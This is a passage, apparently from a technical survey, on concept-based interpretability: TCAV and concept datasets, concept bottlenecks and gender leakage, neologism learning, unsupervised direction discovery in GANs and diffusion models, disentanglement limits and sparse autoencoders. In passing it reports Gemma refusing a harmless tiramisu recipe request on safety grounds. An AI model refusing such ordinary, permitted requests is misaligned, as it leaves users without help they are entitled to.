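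A researcher can also try to find the missing concepts. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) object that TCAV users have to guess which concepts to test and may overlook important ones. Their method, tested mainly on image classifiers, uses Stable Diffusion to generate the concept images. It starts from about 20 seed prompts and trains the generator to produce images with high TCAV scores. This can produce concepts that nobody would have photographed, but the seed prompts still limit where the search begins. Because the method selects images for their high TCAV scores, those scores are no longer independent evidence that a concept matters.

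### The choice of examples

Two researchers can agree on a list of concepts and still get different results, because each concept needs labelled examples and they may use different ones. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this in image classifiers, mainly a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They explained this network with three methods, using each method once with the concept dataset ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden, the collection that Network Dissection uses.

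The first method was a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts in each image. The second was Network Dissection, which labels single units. Some of the results were:

| What the method explains | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hockey arena" prediction | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| "Corn field" prediction | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
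| Unit 9 | plant | potted plant |
| Unit 239 | pool table | horse |
| Unit 257 | tent | bus |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of 123 units received very different labels, though their appendix counts 69. They don't count pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant" as different. Only 7 of the 69 passed Network Dissection's cutoff for both concepts, so units that respond to both seem to explain few of the differences.

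The third method, TCAV, fits a vector to each concept. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, the vectors predicted the concepts well, with an average AUROC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table. Two random directions in a 512-unit layer like this one have a cosine similarity within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time.

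Two vectors for the same concept, learned from different datasets, can have a low cosine similarity and still both detect the concept, because many directions can separate the same examples when activations are correlated. A better test would be to use the vector from one dataset to predict the labels in the other. But even if both vectors detect the concept, TCAV can give it different scores, because the score depends on the dot product of the gradient and the vector.

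Dogs appear in 12.0% of images in the Pascal concept dataset but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a concept dataset that resembles the model's training data. To check the resemblance, they retrained the classifier's last layer on each concept dataset to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. Even with access to all the network's visual features, the retrained layer matched only 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits for any explanation based on the same images, since the labelled concepts contain less information than the features.

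Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned the assumption that a network recognises simple concepts first and infers the scene from them. If it recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower, those should be easier to learn than "bathroom". They trained linear classifiers for the concepts and compared them with the scene classifier using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. They adjusted the scores for how common each concept or scene is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that best explained it all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

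This makes it less plausible that the network predicts "bathroom" from "screen door", but some concepts may have scored badly because they had few examples, as Ramaswamy and colleagues included any concept with more than ten. They recommend explaining a prediction only with concepts that are easier to learn than the predicted class, and note that this is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

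Finally, they tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. One group saw ten example images for each of four scenes and guessed which scene the classifier had predicted for a new image. Before guessing, the other groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were in the new image and saw scores for the four scenes based on their answers.

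| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

People's guesses varied widely in accuracy, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, so the concepts' small advantage over example images is weak evidence that they helped. When people could choose how many concepts an explanation used, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32.

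A shorter list of concepts is easier to read but omits more of what the model uses. Barbiero and colleagues needed about 500 concepts for Steerling-8B. Computing an explanation with a long list and showing only the most important concepts doesn't fully solve this problem. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo that an image classifier correctly labelled "frying" using 332 concepts. The top concepts, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense, but when the classifier used only the top 25, its answer changed to "cooking". The other 307 each had a small effect, but their combined effect was about as large as that of the top 8.

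*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that TCAV results can also change between runs that use the same concept images but different random images, and it gives rules for how many random images are enough. Using more random images reduces this noise but can't remove a systematic difference between ADE20k and Pascal.

The examples raise a slightly different problem for generative models. A GAN can generate the example images itself, so they resemble its output, but another network usually has to label them. For language models, researchers often have a model write the examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which trains probes for concepts in language models, used the same model and prompt to generate all its examples. The paper warns that accuracy on its test set may be misleading because the test and training examples come from the same source. The examples may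 also contain subtle patterns that reveal the label. A probe trained on such text could learn how the writing model expresses a concept instead of the concept itself. Testing the probe on human-written text would be a good check for this.

### Lists and labels made by models

Having a model write the list of concepts and assign the labels saves work, but it adds that model's errors and associations to the study. Tong and colleagues studied a concept bottleneck for recognising activities in photos of people. They asked GPT-3, an older language model, for the features of each activity and the things usually found around it, and used its answers as the concepts. CLIP then scored how well each photo matched each concept. Most concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle", "piano" and "beach".

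Restricting a classifier to these concepts barely reduced its gender bias, though one might expect such a classifier to ignore gender. Tong and colleagues measured how well someone could guess a person's gender from the activity that the classifier predicted. They then subtracted how well someone could guess it from the correct activities after adding enough random errors to match the classifier's performance. The difference, called bias amplification, was 8.68% for an ordinary classifier using CLIP's image features and 8.19% for the concept bottleneck. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 41.5%.

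The likely reason is information leakage. CLIP's score for "kettle" is a number rather than a yes or no, and it might be slightly higher when a woman is in the photo, whether or not there is a kettle. With hundreds of such scores, the classifier can infer gender without a concept for it. When Tong and colleagues removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the classifier, information about gender leaked through other concepts. Keeping only the highest scores for each image helped more. This reduced the bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy when combined with training against a second network trained to predict gender from the output.

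The names in a concept bottleneck don't fully describe the information that passes through it. Tong and colleagues' test works for any property that people have labelled, even if it isn't one of the named concepts.

Machine-made scores can also be wrong about the concept itself. In their redness test, Barbiero and colleagues used copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red, so the correct order was known. The outputs of the three vision-language models, CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, conflicted with one another in most cases and often with the correct order. A concept dataset that relied on these outputs could therefore contain contradictions.

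Barbiero and colleagues then corrected the worst of the three, Moondream2, without retraining it. They made a series of example images ordered by redness, recorded Moondream2's internal representation of each, and matched every test image to the example with the most similar representation. This ordered the test images perfectly. Moondream2's internal representations therefore contained the information needed to order the images, and its errors probably arose when it turned that information into an answer.

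This remedy needs examples whose order is already known, which are easy to make for redness but hard for elegance or menace. The test applies more widely. A researcher changes an input in a way that must strengthen the concept and checks that the score rises. This requires agreement about which change counts as "more", but no correct value for any single image.

### Concepts without words

All these remedies assume that the right concept has a name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that it often doesn't. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share probably differ.

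Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron", a single activation in an OpenAI language model that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it behaves like the human concept. They would give it a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs in ways nobody has worked out yet. They regard this as a defence against confirmation bias, since researchers like to find human-like concepts in networks.

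Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and isn't a generative model in the sense used here. Earlier researchers had searched game-playing networks for concepts that players knew, such as king safety, and had found activations that correlated with them. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people but could be taught. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Schut's team taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles.

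A search based on the established vocabulary of chess would have missed those concepts. The grandmasters' success suggests that people can learn a machine's concepts once somebody finds good examples. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and a strong chess program can check whether a move is good. It is less clear how someone would recognise a new concept in a model that writes emails or draws faces.

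One objection Hewitt and colleagues consider is that larger models will come to share human concepts, as their growing command of language seems to suggest. They reply that models still respond to meaningless changes in a prompt that no person would notice, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. Others hope to map every circuit in a network, or to explain it without any abstraction. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such maps can scale to large models, and note that a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm. They also think the right level of detail isn't obvious, since nobody would explain a network atom by atom.

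The most serious objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express what a single word can't. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that communication would be too cumbersome without short words, which people can also combine, as in "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it weakens the claim in their title. If long descriptions can work, the existing vocabulary is adequate but inconvenient, and the difficulty is finding the right description.

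One proposal is to teach a language model new words, or neologisms. The method adds a word to the model's vocabulary and uses it in prompts such as "Give me a response you think is good", with the new word in place of "good". It pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. Training changes only the vector that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

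In one of the three experiments, the new word stood for a concept of the model's own. Gemma, a Google language model, scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the word was trained to elicit the kind it scored highest. Responses requested as "extremely" good in this new sense got an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for those requested as "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused on safety grounds. This gives a hint of what the word meant, since refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring responses.

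In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, including short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On average, a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and that of the training examples.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each new word meant and tested the answers by replacing the word in the prompt with its description. Descriptions that a second model compiled from Gemma's answers produced 83% of the change, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%. For a word that stood for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave the surprising synonym "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell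 from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

This matters for concept lists because a familiar word may affect a model in a way people don't expect. The gap may be smaller than it looks, though, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers achieved 127% of the target change, but it asked for random words, misspellings and truncated sentences, which produce bad answers but not necessarily the kind in the training examples.

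The researchers chose nearly all of these concepts themselves, so the results mainly show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. The word closest to a machine concept was one for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers didn't know in advance what these responses had in common, but they still chose probability as the property to look for.

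A concept can be missing from the model's vocabulary as well as from the researcher's. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that replacing a single word in a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation performance on average.

### The case for a list

A predefined list makes explicit which concepts an explanation can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues could show that "pool table" becomes "horse" because both concept datasets were available, and anyone who thinks a concept is missing can add it and repeat the analysis. Barbiero and colleagues go further and make a fixed vocabulary a condition of interpretability. They argue that communication between a person and a model is unambiguous only if both use the same concepts with the same meanings. For example, if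 a person thinks an object is round, the model's concept "round" has to apply to it too.

Some questions also specify a concept. A researcher who wants to know whether an image model encodes gender when it draws a doctor doesn't need to discover gender but does need to define it. For such a question, the other concepts on the list matter less than whether the examples separate gender from clothing, hair and setting. Tong and colleagues could detect the leak in their concept bottleneck only because people had already described who was in each photo with words such as "man" and "woman". The classifier had no concept for gender, and the names of its concepts gave little hint of the problem.

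## Finding directions in image generators without prompts or labels

Without a list of concepts, researchers need another way to choose which directions to examine. Many GANs generate an image from 512 numbers, and a 512-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions. Picking them at random doesn't help much. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that every random direction tested changed both pose and appearance. Researchers therefore rank or train directions using a quantity they can compute without labels, and each choice of quantity involves an assumption about what makes a direction meaningful.

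### Variance

GANSpace assumes that the important directions are those along which a generator's internal numbers vary most. StyleGAN, a GAN often used for faces, converts its random input z into another list of 512 numbers, w, and feeds w to all its layers. Härkönen and colleagues draw a million random inputs, record w for each and run principal component analysis (PCA) on the results. The first principal component is the direction along which the samples have the greatest variance. Each later component has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the variance along any unit vector v is vᵀΣv. To edit an image, a user adds a multiple of a component to w and runs the generator again.

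PCA can find directions in w because the network that computes w stretches some directions more than others. It would find none in z, which has the same variance in every direction. BigGAN, another generator, has no w, so Härkönen and colleagues run PCA on the output of its first linear layer and use regression to find the matching directions in z.

To check that the ordering matters, they held the first eight principal coordinates of a cat generator fixed and randomised the other 504. The pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and its background changed. When they randomised only the first eight, the pose and camera angle changed while the cat and its background stayed roughly constant. Repeating the test with eight random directions did not separate pose and camera angle from the cat and its background.

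A single component could change several properties at once. In a face generator, the second component turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes. Users find such combinations of components and layers in a browsing tool, where they move sliders, choose a range of layers and name the result. Some properties still changed together. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth, probably because these properties are correlated in the training photographs.

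Härkönen and colleagues also compared their edits with edits from methods that use labels. Many of their edits looked similar but had slightly more entanglement, meaning that one edit changes several attributes at once. They found the matching edits by hand in the browsing tool, so the comparison shows that someone who already has an attribute in mind can often find it among the components. This is easier than recognising an attribute without knowing what to look for.

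*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, a method that needs no samples and runs in less than a second. A generator's first step typically converts its input z to y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights. Moving z a distance α along a direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the starting point. SeFa finds the directions of length 1 that maximise ‖An‖², which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if A triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, a step of length 1 moves y by 3 along (1, 0), by 1 along (0, 1), and by about 2.2 along the diagonal, so SeFa would rank (1, 0) first.

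*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights. SeFa is also closely related to PCA on y. If the coordinates of z are independent with equal variance, the covariance of y is proportional to AAᵀ, and each principal component of y corresponds to one of SeFa's directions. Like PCA, SeFa therefore favours large variation, which explains one of its failures.

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which trains classifiers on labelled faces to find directions. They edited 2,000 generated faces along each direction and used a separate classifier to measure how five attributes changed. The pose directions did about equally well, changing the pose score by 0.51 for SeFa and 0.53 for InterFaceGAN. SeFa's gender direction changed the gender score by 0.55 but also the age score by 0.46, whereas InterFaceGAN's changed them by 0.59 and 0.20. SeFa's figures for glasses are identical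 to those for gender, so the same direction was apparently used for both. Shen and Zhou acknowledge that SeFa found no direction for glasses, because glasses are not a large variation.

Labels didn't solve this problem either. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed the gender score by 0.37 but the glasses score by only 0.24. SeFa also found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, which InterFaceGAN could not find because it had no classifiers for them.

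Ten annotators then looked at SeFa's top 50 directions for each group of layers in five generators. In the earliest layers, they judged only 9 to 15 of the 50 meaningful, depending on the generator. According to the paper's caption, 36 directions in the last layers of a street-scene generator were meaningful, but only 15 had an obvious effect. These two labels are probably swapped, since a direction with no obvious effect can hardly be meaningful.

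### Sensitivity

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, so it has no single list of numbers equivalent to w. Many of these networks are U-Nets, which shrink the noisy image to a small set of activations, called the bottleneck, and then enlarge it again. Kwon and colleagues had already shown that adding the same vector to the bottleneck has a similar effect on different images.

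In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) first ran PCA on bottleneck activations from generated faces. They found directions for pose, gender, age and smiling, but almost none for local changes such as closing the eyes. They then looked for the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

The Jacobian matrix J measures sensitivity. Each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one activation increases. A small step v in the bottleneck changes the predicted noise by about Jv, so the most sensitive directions are those that maximise ‖Jv‖. SeFa solves the same problem with A in place of J. The Jacobian of a linear layer is always A, but in a diffusion model it depends on the image and the denoising step.

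The bottleneck in Haas and colleagues' model has 32,768 activations and the output has 196,608 numbers, so J has more than six billion entries. They avoid computing it in full. They start with random vectors and repeatedly multiply them by JᵀJ, which stretches each vector most along the most sensitive direction. They keep the vectors perpendicular to one another to find several directions at once.

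Moving along the resulting directions opened the mouth, closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows. Directions computed from one face had similar effects on others. A user can also mark a region of the image and search for the directions that change that region most.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, use a different Jacobian. They look for small changes to the noisy image that change the bottleneck most, whereas Haas and colleagues look for changes to the bottleneck that change the output most. Park and colleagues therefore assume that a large change inside the network corresponds to a meaningful change in the picture. To get directions that work on many images, they match similar directions from different images and average them.

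Their edits at the start of denoising changed coarse attributes such as hair length, and edits halfway through changed finer ones such as make-up and wrinkles. The direction for long hair also turned a man into a woman, which they attribute to the training data having few long-haired men. In Stable Diffusion they found fewer directions, some of which caused abrupt changes.

Both teams show that random directions have little effect or degrade the image. This is evidence that the discovered directions are not arbitrary, but people still name them by looking at edited images. Haas and colleagues say that the effects "must be interpreted manually". Their directions were harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms than for faces, which appear in a standard position in the training set.

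Haas and colleagues' supervised variant shows what labels add. They compute a concept vector, as a difference of averages, from the generated faces that a classifier scores highest and lowest for an attribute. They measured its effects with CLIP, using prompts such as "A person wearing glasses". The glasses direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, but the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. They then removed the parts of the glasses direction that lay along the directions for other attributes, with the same kind of projection as in amnesic probing:

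| Effect of the glasses direction on | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Labels made it possible to measure the entanglement and remove most of it, although they did not prevent it. The effect on hats grew, which nobody would have noticed if hats had not been on the list.

### Contrast

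*NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) trains directions to have consistent and distinct effects, whereas variance and sensitivity both favour large changes. The method uses about 100 unlabelled images from one domain, such as faces, and typically trains 100 directions. Each direction is a vector that replaces the text prompt in Stable Diffusion. Given a noisy version of image a, the model predicts the noise once with direction j and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions, Δⱼᵃ, is the effect of direction j on image a.

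A positive pair consists of the effects of one direction on two different images, which should be similar. A negative pair consists of the effects of two different directions on the same image, which should differ. The loss for direction j is

L = −log [ Σ exp(sim(Δⱼᵃ, Δⱼᵇ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(Δⱼᵃ, Δᵢᵃ)/τ) ]

The top sum runs over pairs of different images a and b, and the bottom sum over images a and other directions i. The function sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Training lowers the loss. Suppose there are two images and two directions, with a similarity of 0.8 for the positive pairs and 0.1 for the negative pairs. The loss is then −(0.8 − 0.1)/0.5 = −1.4. If the similarities were swapped, it would be +1.4.

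This objective can find small edits, including lipstick, that PCA might rank very low. But it assumes that a meaningful edit changes the predicted noise in a similar way for every image. That suits portraits in which the mouth is always in about the same place, but it probably works less well for images with less consistent layouts. With only 10 directions, the method found coarse edits such as age and race, and with 50 or 100 it also found changes to lips, chins and eyebrows. Training on 1,000 photos gave the same directions as training on 100. When Dalva and Yanardag used 100 images generated by Stable Diffusion instead of photos, they found only eight directions.

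The researchers named the NoiseCLR directions themselves, then used CLIP to test five of them: "Indian", "Asian", "mustache", "child" and "lipstick". Each direction raised the score for its own name, by between 11.0 and 48.9 percentage points. The "child" direction raised the "child" score by 32.8 points but lowered the "Indian" score by 37.7, which the researchers attribute to biases in Stable Diffusion. Fifty people also rated edits from NoiseCLR and four other methods on a scale from 1 to 5. NoiseCLR scored highest, with 2.65 for the quality of the edit and 3.05 for leaving other attributes alone, though both scores are near the middle of the scale.

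### Differences within one prompt

NoiseCLR needs a collection of images that someone has chosen. ELROND, the method that Skierś and colleagues developed, needs only pairs of images generated from one prompt. They process each pair, i and j, as follows:

1. They add noise to image i.
2. The model uses the prompt to predict the clean image from the noisy one.
3. They measure the squared difference between this prediction and image j.
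4. They compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the numbers that represent one word of the prompt, such as "elf".

The gradient is g = 2Jᵀ(f − zⱼ), where f is the prediction, zⱼ is image j in the model's compressed format, and J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the word's numbers. Changing those numbers in the direction −g moves the prediction towards image j. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any differences between the images that small changes to the word can't affect. PCA or a sparse autoencoder then decomposes the gradients.

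Skierś and colleagues tested this method against a known answer by training a small diffusion model on coloured shapes. Squares varied only in the three colour channels, triangles also in size, and circles also in size and position, so the correct numbers of dimensions were 3, 4 and 6. The recovered subspaces (all combinations of the directions found) covered between 94% and 97% of the correct ones. For circles the method returned eight dimensions, but moving along the two extra ones changed the image six to nine times as much as moving in random directions. The model had apparently learned to respond to inputs that correspond to nothing in its training data.

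This is unusually strong evidence, but only for the subspace as a whole, because the score would be the same if every direction within it mixed size with colour.

For large models, Skierś and colleagues measured how much images changed using DreamSim, a perceptual distance. Discovered directions moved images by 0.22 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for random directions of the same length. Forty people compared collages and preferred ELROND's for diversity and creativity, but rated their quality about equal to that of images from the unmodified model. They judged whole collages, so the study doesn't show whether any single direction has a clear meaning. PCA returned between 65 and 95 directions per concept, and the sparse autoencoder returned more than 1,400. Some directions had no visible effect, and others produced chaotic textures.

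### Selection by eye

None of these algorithms needs a label to run, but people make decisions before and after the search:

| Method | Before the search | After looking at images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GANSpace | Which layer to analyse | Components, range of layers, strength, names |
| SeFa | Which layers' weights to combine | Which direction stands for which attribute |
| Jacobian methods | Denoising step, sometimes a region of the image | Directions to show, strength, names |
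| NoiseCLR | Images, number of directions | Names, directions to test, steps at which to apply them |
| ELROND | Prompt, word to vary, cutoff for keeping a component | Strength, examples to show |

In most cases, the researchers who developed the method also chose which directions to show. An edited picture is evidence that a direction does something, but it doesn't show how many others did nothing useful. There can be many candidates. Haas and colleagues compute separate directions at every denoising step, so three directions at each of 50 steps would give 150. Shen and Zhou's count out of 50 is more informative than a gallery of successes because it includes the failures.

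NoiseCLR's test with CLIP has a related weakness. CLIP can score a direction only against a word, so the test could not evaluate directions that didn't already have a name.

The choice of pictures may also explain a disagreement about PCA. Haas and colleagues show clear edits of pose, smile, gender and age from PCA on the bottleneck. Park and colleagues applied the same idea to another face model, as a comparison for their own method, and report severe distortion or entanglement. The difference could come from the model, how each team applied the edits or which examples they chose, and a few pictures from each team aren't enough to tell. Both teams could have shown the first ten components without skipping any.

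### Axes the data cannot determine

Better selection would not remove a more basic problem. Suppose a face generator has two independent inputs, a for age and l for lighting, both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance matrix is the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (a + l)/√2 and v = (l − a)/√2

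u and v each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the covariance matrix is still I. The same holds for any rotation R, because RIRᵀ = I. The mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (a, l), even though raising u makes the face both older and brighter.

A second generator could take u and v as its inputs, convert them back to a and l internally, and produce the same faces equally often. No one could tell from the faces alone which pair is real. PCA can't identify the real pair either, because the variance along a direction at angle θ is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 for every θ. If age had a variance of 4, the variance along that direction would be 4cos²θ + sin²θ, which is greatest at θ = 0. PCA would then find age, because the real factors happened to be perpendicular and to differ in variance.

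In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a much more general result. It covers any two or more independent factors z whose distribution has a density, including distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z) almost everywhere. One way to build such a function is to convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. Two generators can then produce the same distribution of images, one from z and the other from f(z). A method that separates the factors of one must mix those of the other, and the images don't show which generator made them. Unsupervised disentanglement, which means recovering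 each factor in its own coordinate, is therefore impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit, as Locatello and colleagues point out. It also does not rule out recovering the space that the factors span, as ELROND did for the coloured shapes, since a rotation within that space leaves the space unchanged. Labels can also identify the individual factors. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues recommend considering settings where a few labels or weaker supervision are available.

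The theorem also assumes that a method sees only the data, whereas SeFa and the Jacobian methods examine a trained generator, whose weights can favour some directions even if the distribution of images doesn't. In the example, however, the generator that takes u and v is as good as the one that takes a and l. If training produced the generator that takes u and v, a method that accurately recovered its input axes would return the mixtures, which would describe the network correctly but not separate age from lighting.

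Locatello and colleagues also tested how much the problem matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and much of the rest came from settings and random starting points. Settings that had worked on one dataset beat randomly chosen ones on another only 59.3% of the time. They found no way to distinguish good runs from bad ones without labels. The figures may not carry over to GANs and diffusion models, which work differently, but it is also difficult to choose between results from those models without labels.

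Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the underlying factors are independent and not Gaussian. It can recover these factors if activations are a linear mixture of them, but no such general guarantee exists for nonlinear mixtures. Härkönen and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's principal coordinates were already nearly independent and looked almost Gaussian, which leaves little structure for ICA to use. Even so, *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan, 2023) reports that replacing PCA with ICA in GANSpace gave better and less entangled edits. Sparse autoencoders choose axes by assuming instead that only a few features are active at a time.

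## Sparse autoencoders and what they assume

The idea that a few features at a time are enough comes from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace it to researchers who suspected that the brain represents each thing it perceives with a few signals drawn from a large set. In the 1990s, others broke natural images down this way and found components that matched the behaviour of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same principle to a network's activations.

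### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has a dictionary of m directions, which are its features. Usually m is much larger than d, the number of activations in the layer. From a list of activations h, the SAE computes one coefficient per feature, then uses the coefficients to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature is active if its coefficient is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder multiplies every direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. The two b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce this loss over many activations:

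L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant λ. Neither term contains a label or a word, and neither depends on what later layers do with the activations.

Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same when a coefficient changes slightly, so training would get no signal from it. The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, an SAE could halve every coefficient and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Second, the penalty makes the coefficients too small. If a feature has the same direction as an activation of length 5, the loss for a coefficient z is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2.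 With λ = 1, the coefficient is 4.5 instead of 5.

TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. They keep the k largest coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero, so an image of a blank wall gets as many features as one of a crowded street. BatchTopK selects the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more features than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any coefficient below it to zero.

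Researchers choose two main settings: the width m, which limits how many features the dictionary can hold, and λ or k, which controls how many of them describe any one input. Fewer active features make a description easier to read but less accurate. A wider dictionary usually lowers the error, though some of its features may never activate. Barez and colleagues estimate that these "dead" features make up as much as 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE.

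### How the loss chooses a concept

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for redness and one for squareness, and a red square produces (3, 4). An SAE with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds this exactly with coefficients of 3 and 4, so the L1 penalty is 7. An SAE with the single feature (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, rebuilds it exactly with a coefficient of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the penalty is 5. No dictionary of length-1 features can rebuild it exactly with a smaller penalty, since 5 is the straight-line distance from zero to (3, 4).

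The L1 penalty therefore favours one feature for "red square" over separate features for "red" and "square", even if the network computes colour and shape separately. A TopK SAE with k = 1 also favours the combined feature, because either separate feature alone would leave an error. With k = 2, the combined feature and the pair of separate features both reconstruct the activation exactly, so their loss is the same.

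Other inputs can favour separate features. If a red circle produces (3, 0), the combined feature's best reconstruction on its own is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), which leaves a squared error of 5.76. A dictionary with room for only two features will probably separate colour from shape if red things come in many shapes. If red and square nearly always occur together in the ratio 3 to 4, separating them brings little benefit. A dictionary with room for three features can include "red", "square" and "red square", and "red" may then stay inactive for red squares.

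*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives a larger version of this example, with three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every combination, with two active at a time. A wider dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours learning "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

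### Features in Stable Diffusion

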